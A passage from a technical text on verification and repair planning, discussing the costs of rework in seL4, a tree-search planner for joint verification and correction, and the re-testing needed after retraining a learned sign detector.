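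Repairs have their own drawbacks and can go wrong. When verification exposed a few rare defects in a speed-critical part of seL4, the extra checks needed to fix them slowed a common operation from 224 to 259 processor cycles, though later work recovered nearly all of the loss. Xu and colleagues assume that rework restores confidence to the level it would have reached had the failed activity succeeded, and that rework costs up to 50% more at the last of the five steps than at the first. *A UCB-based Tree Search Approach to Joint Verification-Correction Strategy* (Xu, Deng and Salado, 2022) drops the assumption that repair follows automatically. Its planner chooses what to check and whether to replace a faulty part, modify the product or change the design. This is more realistic, but it further increases the number of possible plans.

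For a learned component, the assumption that a repair never harms a safe component is the hardest to defend. If developers add images of faded signs and retrain a sign detector, it may then miss more signs in rain. Kapusta and colleagues have developers verify each improvement and then check that it solves the original problem, which can mean repeating much of the earlier assessment. The cost of a repair should include this repeated work. If retraining costs 1 unit and repeating the tests costs 6, the repair costs 7. In the example above, a repair at that cost would no longer be worthwhile at a confidence of 0.98 if its chance of success fell from 90% to 40%.
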